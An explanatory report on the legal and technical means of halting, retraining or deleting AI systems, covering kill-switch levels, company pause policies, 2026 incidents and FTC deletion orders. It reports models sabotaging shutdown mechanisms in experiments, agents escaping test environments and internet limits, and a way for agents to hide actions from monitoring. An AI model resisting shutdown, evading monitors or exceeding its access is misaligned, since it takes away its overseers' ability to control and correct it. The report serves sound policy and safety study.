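# Who can legally shut down or retrain an AI system, and whether concentrating that power creates risk

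## What it means to halt, change or retrain an AI system, and where the right to order it comes from

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a model and the computers and software that run it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A developer produces the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model does well on a huge body of data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Halting an AI system means stopping people from developing, offering or using it, temporarily or permanently. Retraining it means changing what it does by training it further or by training it again on different data.

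Companies shut down and retrain their own AI systems all the time. Regulators, courts and government officials can also order them to, on widely differing legal grounds, few of which were written with AI in mind. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) reviewed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve and when operation may resume. The power to order a halt therefore usually comes from older law. The best-known case, the US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide, was an export-control measure.

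### Being able to stop a system and being allowed to

Technical control is the practical ability to halt or change an AI system, while legal authority is the right to order someone to do so. Different parties often hold the two. For example, a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers, may be running a customer's model that has begun to do harm. The provider's engineers can cut the power within minutes, but the contract may oblige them to keep the servers running, and the provider could be sued for cutting off a customer who has broken no term. A judge can order the power cut but cannot cut it herself, and if the provider ignores her, she can only punish it for contempt.

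Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, to try to measure how often control is missing and how often authority is missing. Two language models from rival laboratories classified each incident independently, and Perez settled the hard cases. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of those 972, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126.

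That ratio probably overstates the share of legal gaps. Under the coding rules, deepfakes and similar material that spreads over platforms counted as legal gaps, but many of these cases would be technical gaps if no one can reliably screen such material. The two language models also agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, technical gaps instead outnumbered legal ones, 30 to 5.

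### From switching off a feature to ordering a retraining

The mildest intervention restricts a feature or a class of users. The provider can block certain requests with a filter before they reach the model, remove one of the model's tools, or close some accounts, and can reverse each of these by changing a setting. Restricting a class of users only works if the provider can tell users apart. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an order against foreign users led to a shutdown for everyone.

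When a provider suspends access, it stops answering requests. The model's weights don't change, and the provider can restore the service whenever it is free to do so. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with access to email, files or other software. Suspending access doesn't cancel the tasks an agent has already scheduled or the instructions it has already sent, and Perez points out that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn.

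To stop a training run, the developer halts the computation before the model is finished. Developers normally save copies of the weights at intervals, so they can resume from the latest copy and lose mostly time and the cost of idle machines.

Withdrawal takes a finished model off the market, and recall extends this to copies already in customers' hands. If the model ran only on the developer's own servers, withdrawing it is technically the same as suspending it indefinitely. A recall can also leave the product in use. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, Tesla sent out a software update and the cars stayed on the road.

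Deleting the weights is different, because nobody can undo it without paying to repeat the whole training. It is also very hard for an outsider to confirm that no copy remains, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. The US deletion orders that Perez describes rely on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury.

An order to retrain belongs at the far end of the scale because the authority decides how the system behaves, not only whether it runs. It may still sound milder than deletion, since the company keeps a working product. Retraining can mean two things. The developer can train the existing weights further until the behaviour changes, which is comparatively cheap. Or it can start from scratch on other data, to get rid of what the model learned from material it should never have had, which may cost about as much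 as the original training. In either case, a developer that has kept the old weights can go back to them.

### Where in the machinery a stop takes hold

Anyone who wants to stop a running system must also choose where to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide for policymakers published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines a kill switch as any means of rapidly shutting down a process that people believe is contributing to an ongoing harm. It describes a series of "intervention levels", from the hardware up to the software through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control there, and the owner need not be the developer. At every level, the owner can act narrowly or bluntly.

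| Level | A narrow act | A blunt act | Who usually has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip in a cluster | The data-centre operator |
| Data centre | Shut down the machines that run one model | Cut power to the whole site | A cloud company, or a developer with its own site |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Internet and network providers |
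| Model service | Revoke one customer's access | Close the service to everyone | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model |
| Agent software | Withdraw one password or permission | Block the program altogether | Whoever runs the agent, often a customer |

Someone far from a data centre could one day be able to disable its chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank on security policy, proposed that an AI chip should work only with a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, so that refusing to renew the key would disable the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, avoids mandatory kill switches and would bar features that disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave preliminary grades to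 a long list of such measures. They saw no technological hurdle to restrictions at the level of the data centre, but put mechanisms inside the chip in their lowest class, for measures without even a functional prototype.

Agent software is a promising place for a stop because a model only produces text. If the text is a request to send an email, a separate, conventional program that holds the email account has to carry it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its password or cut its connection, and Perez stresses that this works whatever the model produces. Telling the model to accept a shutdown is less reliable. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. These were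 contrived tests, and nobody knows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, but they suggest that a legal right to stop a system is little use unless somebody holds a control that the system can't alter.

The right level depends on the incident, and the party that notices the trouble may control only one level. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not identify or switch off the agents. Feldgoise and colleagues think that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for broad measures at several levels, which would take more coordination and cause more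 collateral damage than blocking one abusive customer.

### Why hosted models can be recalled and open-weight models cannot

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider owns or rents. Every request passes through those servers, so the provider can patch the model, filter what it does, or refuse to answer. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download. It can remove the file from its own page, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. If it is ordered to retrain the model, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

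Barnett and colleagues looked for ways around this and found little that is ready. Developers might build models that run only on particular hardware, or models that resist further training by someone who wants to bring out a dangerous ability, but both ideas got the lowest grade for readiness. Large models need a good deal of computing power, so a blunter option, in principle, is to cut it off at the data centre. Doing the same for a model small enough to run on a home computer would mean monitoring consumer hardware, which also got the lowest grade.

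Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that the useful time for an authority to intervene on an open-weight model is before publication. She adds that the government should show, before restricting an American hosted model, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the ability it fears, because otherwise users will move to models that no US authority can patch or switch off. This seems right where the alternatives are equivalent. But a company and a government are likely to disagree about whether they are, and testing it takes time that an emergency may not allow.

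### Four sources of the right to order a halt

Most halts rest on ownership and contract. A developer may switch off its own model without justifying the decision to anyone, except as its promises to customers require. Private decisions of this kind make up 76 of the 241 stops that Perez found, more than any other type. Between companies, the contract determines who may cut off whom and for what reasons. No official reviews the decision unless somebody sues, and a court may then take years to decide. For example, LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a firm that automatically collected data from its pages. hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against the block, which an appeals court upheld twice. A district court upheld LinkedIn's contract terms in November 2022, more than five years after the block.

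Legislators can also delegate the power to an agency. Under a licensing rule, the company must show that it meets the conditions and get permission before it may develop, release or export a model. Under market supervision, the company can sell the product without prior permission, and the agency must find a breach or a risk before it can restrict the product or order a recall. How far an agency can act without a court varies even within one country. A US workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit is impracticable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not need a judge's approval in March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect, days after a second crash and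 before any finding of cause. Courts review such orders afterwards, in the United States mostly under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must make decisions. On Perez's reading, no American instrument specific to AI gives an agency a comparable power over a running system.

Courts can order a halt when someone with a legal claim asks for one, whether an injured person, a rival company or a government agency. An order before trial is hard to get. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court said that the claimant must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. The losing side can appeal. Of the four routes, this one requires the most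 proof, and it depends on a claimant who notices the harm and can pay for a lawsuit. Perez counted 41 court-ordered stops, including a Brazilian court's 2022 order against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

A president or minister typically holds emergency and national-security powers, which are the fastest to use. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, listed those that a US administration could apply to the most capable AI models without new legislation. The export rules require a licence for some exports, including software and data. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad sanctions once the president has declared an emergency. In a national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to seize or shut down electronic "devices", a word that possibly covers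 computers and servers. They expected further use of the export rules, thought section 606(c) unlikely to be used, and doubted that all these powers together could amount to a full licensing regime.

An official using such powers often only has to determine that an emergency or a security risk exists, and the evidence may stay secret. A company can still go to court afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) groups the likely challenges to US restrictions on AI into free speech, administrative law and due process. But judges have traditionally deferred to the government on national security, and even a company that wins may spend a year offline waiting for the ruling.

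### Five questions to ask of any halt

One can compare uses of these powers by asking who finds the danger, who gives the order, on what evidence, how long the order lasts, and who can overturn it. The answers matter most when a single office controls nearly all of these things, which is what people mean when they warn of concentrated power.

Often one body finds the danger and another gives the order. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the most capable models by agreement with their developers but has no authority to restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, can restrict them, but testing is not its main job. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* recommends that the bureau act only on a written finding from CAISI, but concedes that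 companies may stop sharing information with the testers once a disclosure can lead to a ban. Heavy industry has faced a similar split. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

The US position on evidence was unclear enough in August 2026 that five senators wrote to the administration to ask what standards decide whether a model poses a security risk and which legal authorities it meant to rely on, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The developer holds much of the relevant evidence, so an official may have to judge a company's model largely on what the company has chosen to measure.

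An order can stay in force until a condition is met, without a set end date. The FAA set no end date when it grounded the 737 MAX, and it lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again. An order of this kind ends when someone proves that the risk is gone, so the company needs to know what will count as proof and who will judge it. A fixed term, like the sixty days in the Clean Air Act, avoids that uncertainty, but the danger may well last longer than the term.

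The right to challenge an order in court can give less protection than it appears to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department then issued a new order that did much the same. The district judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding, ruling that the injunction covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

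## Developers' own power to pause, withdraw and retrain their models

A developer needs no statute to halt or retrain its own model, because it holds the weights and its terms of service usually let it change or end the service. Lawyers still dispute whether copyright protects weights, but developers have so far kept enough control without it by holding the weights and keeping them secret. The developer decides how the next version should behave, trains it and deploys it, and customers often receive it with their next request.

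### What a customer can claim

Customers have very little legal claim to a model that its developer withdraws. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its ChatGPT service on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested. OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days, although they had no enforceable right to it, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

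OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to discontinue a service, and promise advance notice and a refund for any prepaid, unused service. Anthropic promises at least sixty days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A large customer may negotiate more protection, such as a guaranteed level of availability, but the usual remedy for a breach is a credit on a later bill. The contracts also cap damages, so a firm that has built its product around one model is unlikely to recover the cost of rebuilding it around another. A customer who has paid to train a hosted model further on their own data normally cannot take the resulting model elsewhere.

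Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a supplier may change a continuing service only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer may end the contract free of charge. This right doesn't oblige the supplier to keep the old model running if the contract allows the change.

Nobody outside the company has even these claims to an unreleased model, and most of the pauses of 2026 involved unreleased models.

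### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

OpenAI's first halt came directly after the Hugging Face incident in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most capable models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each suspended job to decide whether it could resume.

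On 7 August OpenAI announced a problem with Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the incident. After preliminary tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the rulebook required the slowdown.

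On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a higher score for better results. OpenAI used the time to make its training environments more secure, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August while it tried out the safeguards on smaller runs. Many jobs involving Astra stayed suspended until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. Fortune (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

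The September pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left people unsure whether to stop it at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false. If the procedure applied here, they missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central stop control for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but staff must still decide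 whether to use it.

OpenAI gave up training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after this pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness affecting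 its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them.

Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also records that the company held the model back.

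OpenAI presented these as company decisions, and its 18 August announcement does not name anyone who made them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision.

Probably no one outside OpenAI could have compelled it to halt the training run. The federal government would have had to stretch a general power, such as export control, to cover a training run inside one American company. A court would have needed a claimant, perhaps Hugging Face, who could show that further harm was likely. Outsiders would have found it even harder to reverse a halt, because no customer had a contract for an unfinished model. A shareholder could have sued the directors over lost revenue, but courts in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, seldom second-guess directors' good-faith business decisions.

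### Anthropic's pauses in the same summer

Anthropic also stopped some of its own work. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic also made these decisions itself, and outsiders would have had no better means of forcing or reversing them than they had with OpenAI's. The two companies differ more in the rules they set for themselves and in the bodies that oversee those rules.

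### Who has the last word at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: hacking, automating AI research, and helping with biological and chemical weapons. It addresses only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each ability. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model is Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

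The rule for the Critical level requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by deciding what the safeguards should be. This is roughly what happened with Astra, when OpenAI drew up stricter requirements, let the work that met them continue and suspended the rest. That reading of the rule is defensible because the halt is meant to get better safeguards in place, but nobody outside the company had a say in it.

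OpenAI also decides whether a model is at the Critical level. Fortune reported in August that the company had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but in its own announcement OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it expected to update it again before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. OpenAI may therefore have had a Critical model before it finished updating the rules for one.

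Under the framework, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior employees. The group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or his delegate may accept or reject. He can also decide without the group, and he appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Employees may raise concerns about breaches and ask for a summary of the test results. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

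OpenAI's board is the main internal check on its chief executive, Sam Altman. It has used its power over him once, when it dismissed him in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a largely new board. The episode wasn't about a particular model, but it suggests that directors may find it hard to insist on an unpopular halt if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

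The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in October 2025. OpenAI began as a charity, and they supervise charities in the states where it is incorporated and based. It needed them not to object when it reorganised its business into a company with ordinary shareholders, OpenAI Group, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. In return they secured several commitments. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

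These commitments matter more than the framework in one respect, because OpenAI made them to public officials who can take it to court. But the strongest power they include is the power to stop a release, and the dangers of summer 2026 arose in training and testing, before any release. The committee also oversees development and can demand safety measures there, but it is less clear that it can stop a training run. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the August pause. The attorneys general can enforce the arrangement if OpenAI breaks it, but they did not gain the power to halt a model themselves, so they can't overrule the committee when it allows a release.

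California has since made some of a developer's promises enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies the relevant parts of its approach to the new legal requirements. The practices that go beyond those requirements remain in its Preparedness Framework, where the state may find them harder to enforce. The Act also lets developers amend their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

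### Anthropic's policy and its trust

In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy became a template for the industry, and OpenAI acknowledges in its own framework that it borrowed from it.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the change as dialling back the language on pauses. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety plans and regular reports about its models' risks.

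A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the rivals may take the lead and leave the world with models from less careful companies. But the old pledge was meant to hold in a close race, when a developer is most likely to lack a clear lead and every company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic did pause some of its work in the summer after the change, so the new policy doesn't prevent pauses, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to when it decides not to pause.

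The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission. Its trustees own no shares in the company but have the right to choose a majority of its directors. They can't order a halt themselves. They would have to appoint directors who would order one or replace a chief executive who refused, and that could take months. The Trust therefore protects the company's course over years better than it guards against a single bad decision. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

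### How few people it takes to alter a deployed system

Company rules work only if changes go through the company's procedures. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is the written instructions that the provider places before every conversation. The changed prompt instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject, and it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

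xAI said the next day that the modification was unauthorised, that it broke internal policy, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch the system around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. In February of the same year, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior colleague said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

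In both cases, a few lines of text, possibly written by one person, changed what a very large number of people read, without any retraining. Users noticed within hours because Grok's answers were odd. A subtler instruction, say to present one party's policies a little more favourably, could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Retraining a model takes more people and computing power and leaves more traces, but the result is harder for an outsider to detect because there is no written instruction to read.

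Publishing prompts and requiring review make it harder for a lone employee to make such a change, but they do much less to stop the head of the company, who can tell the reviewers to approve it.

### What Anthropic's constitution tells Claude about its own shutdown

Anthropic has tried to make the model itself an obstacle to this kind of misuse. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave and is used in its training. Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. It may voice disagreement and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

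The constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. A user, a business customer or an individual Anthropic employee who has gone around those processes doesn't have the same standing. The constitution's reasons are that current laws and norms make the company responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and that a model which chose a different overseer for itself would already be out of control. It does not claim that Anthropic is especially wise. The government has no separate role in this arrangement, so a lawful order to halt Claude would presumably reach the model through the company, which would have to obey the order.

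Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has bypassed Anthropic's processes, for example by stealing its weights or training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. The constitution also says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

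Even then, Claude should generally not deceive anyone or fight a shutdown or retraining, because it might be wrong about who is legitimate, or someone might fool it with false evidence. A model that resists whenever it believes its overseers are corrupt is dangerous if it is wrong, whereas a model that merely stops working does limited harm. The drawback is that a thief who has the weights can retrain Claude without active resistance, so Claude's refusal can delay a usurper but can't defeat one who has the time and skill to train the refusal away.

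It is also uncertain how closely any model follows such a document. OpenAI revised its comparable text, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and the company is exploring new training methods to close the gap. The shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues are another reason for caution. As with the safety frameworks, each company can also rewrite its document and train the next model on the new text.

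### The case for company rules, and the objection to them

The best argument for leaving these powers with developers is that they can act early. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger, whereas a regulator might first have had to establish that the danger existed. A developer's staff also see a training run as it happens and have the technical control to stop it. It also helps if developers publish their rules, because employees, journalists and rival companies can then point to a breach.

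The pauses were also costly. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It did this without an order from anyone. A company has selfish reasons to act this way, since an escaped agent can expose it to lawsuits, lost customers and new legislation, but those reasons can still lead to good decisions.

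Critics reply that the company writes, interprets and amends its own rules. Within one year, OpenAI interpreted its Critical threshold while rewriting the framework that contains it, and Anthropic removed its most demanding promise. OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

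The record of 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. It shows that developers will pause for days or weeks after their own models have caused trouble, but it includes no case of a leading developer giving up a large commercial advantage for months because of a danger outsiders couldn't yet see. The public also learns about the pauses that companies announce, but can't count the times a company should have paused and didn't.

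OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still drafting the rules. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the federal government power to halt models.

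### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for evaluators from independent organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

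At present, the public mostly depends on the developer to notice a problem and disclose it. Embedded evaluators would allow outsiders to find problems too. In a trial review, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to escape monitoring, which OpenAI then had to fix. The review was incomplete, however, because they had not checked the fixes when they reported.

The accord probably adds least at OpenAI, which already had a safety committee with the power to stop releases, and more at signatories that had no such body. Its most useful element may be the auditor, if the auditor can publish findings that the company dislikes. The promises are voluntary, but a company that falsely claims to be keeping them may face a claim for deceiving consumers.

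The evaluators and auditors cannot stop a model themselves. They can only warn the chief executive, the board or the public, and rely on one of them to act. The companies could also end these arrangements, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the evaluators would have legal grounds to object only if their contracts provided them.

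## Orders to delete or retrain a model: consumer-protection, privacy and copyright law

If a company obtained its training data unlawfully, a consumer-protection agency, privacy regulator or court may be able to make it delete the data and anything it built from them, including the model, even without powers specific to AI. Lawyers call an order to delete the model algorithmic disgorgement, after an old remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over what they gained from a wrong. Here the gain is the model. Because the remedy depends on how the company got its data, it can't be used against a dangerous model trained on lawfully obtained data.

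### Four orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law across most of the economy. Its first order of this kind concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled American voters. In 2014 the company and Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, arranged for people to be paid a few dollars each to take a survey and let an app collect their Facebook profile data. Commissioner Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that, after half of the participants refused access, the company and Kogan added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information, but it collected users' Facebook IDs anyway. The app collected data from at least 250,000 users and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality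 from the pages people had "liked", and the company matched the scores to voter records.

The FTC found the promise deceptive. Its *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the effective date to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from them, and then required the company to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Nobody litigated the case. The company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, which allowed the FTC to treat the allegations as true. Kogan and the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled and also had to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from them.

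Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they switched the feature on, but switched it on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, with no way to turn it off. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company ninety days to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data of Ever's users. Everalbum agreed without admitting the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The order became final in May 2021.

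The law firm Skadden (2021) contrasted the Everalbum order with earlier ones, although the Cambridge Analytica order had already covered algorithms. A better contrast is the FTC's 2019 settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data, which let the companies keep what they had trained on the data. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair. She argued that a company that misuses people's data should give up the algorithms it derived from the data, just as a company that sells a product deceptively has to give up the money. Everalbum may have lost little, because it had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and Paravision said its current model used none of the app's data.

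The third case involved a weight-loss app that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered to children as young as eight. According to the FTC, the companies collected names, birth dates, weights and records of meals without valid parental consent, and the sign-up process encouraged younger children to say that they were over thirteen. The companies agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them and to pay $1.5 million, and a federal court approved the order in March 2022. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* notes that the FTC had not previously required the deletion of algorithms under COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy.

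The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness, not deception, because the company had never tested the system's accuracy or taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and required it to instruct other companies that had received them to do the same. Rite Aid, which was in bankruptcy, signed the agreement in December 2023, and a federal judge approved it two months later.

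The order also bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. This part is a halt order that applies to any such system, whoever built it and whatever data they used.

### Why nobody has tested the FTC's power

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC can hold its own proceeding and order a company to stop, as it did with Cambridge Analytica, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction under Section 13(b), as it did with Rite Aid. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, which is why Everalbum paid nothing. The FTC has asked Congress to change this. WW and Kurbo paid penalties because the children's privacy law provides for them. A company that violates an existing order can also face penalties.

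None of these provisions mentions models. The FTC justifies deletion by arguing that a company that keeps using a model still profits from the unlawful practice. A company could reply that its model contains no personal data, and that destroying it would be a punishment, which the law doesn't authorise. The Supreme Court read the FTC's powers narrowly in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), ruling that Section 13(b) provides for injunctions but doesn't let the agency recover money for consumers. An order to delete a model looks more like an injunction than a refund does, so it might well survive a challenge. The FTC hasn't had to defend the point in these four cases, because three of the companies agreed to the orders and the fourth didn't respond.

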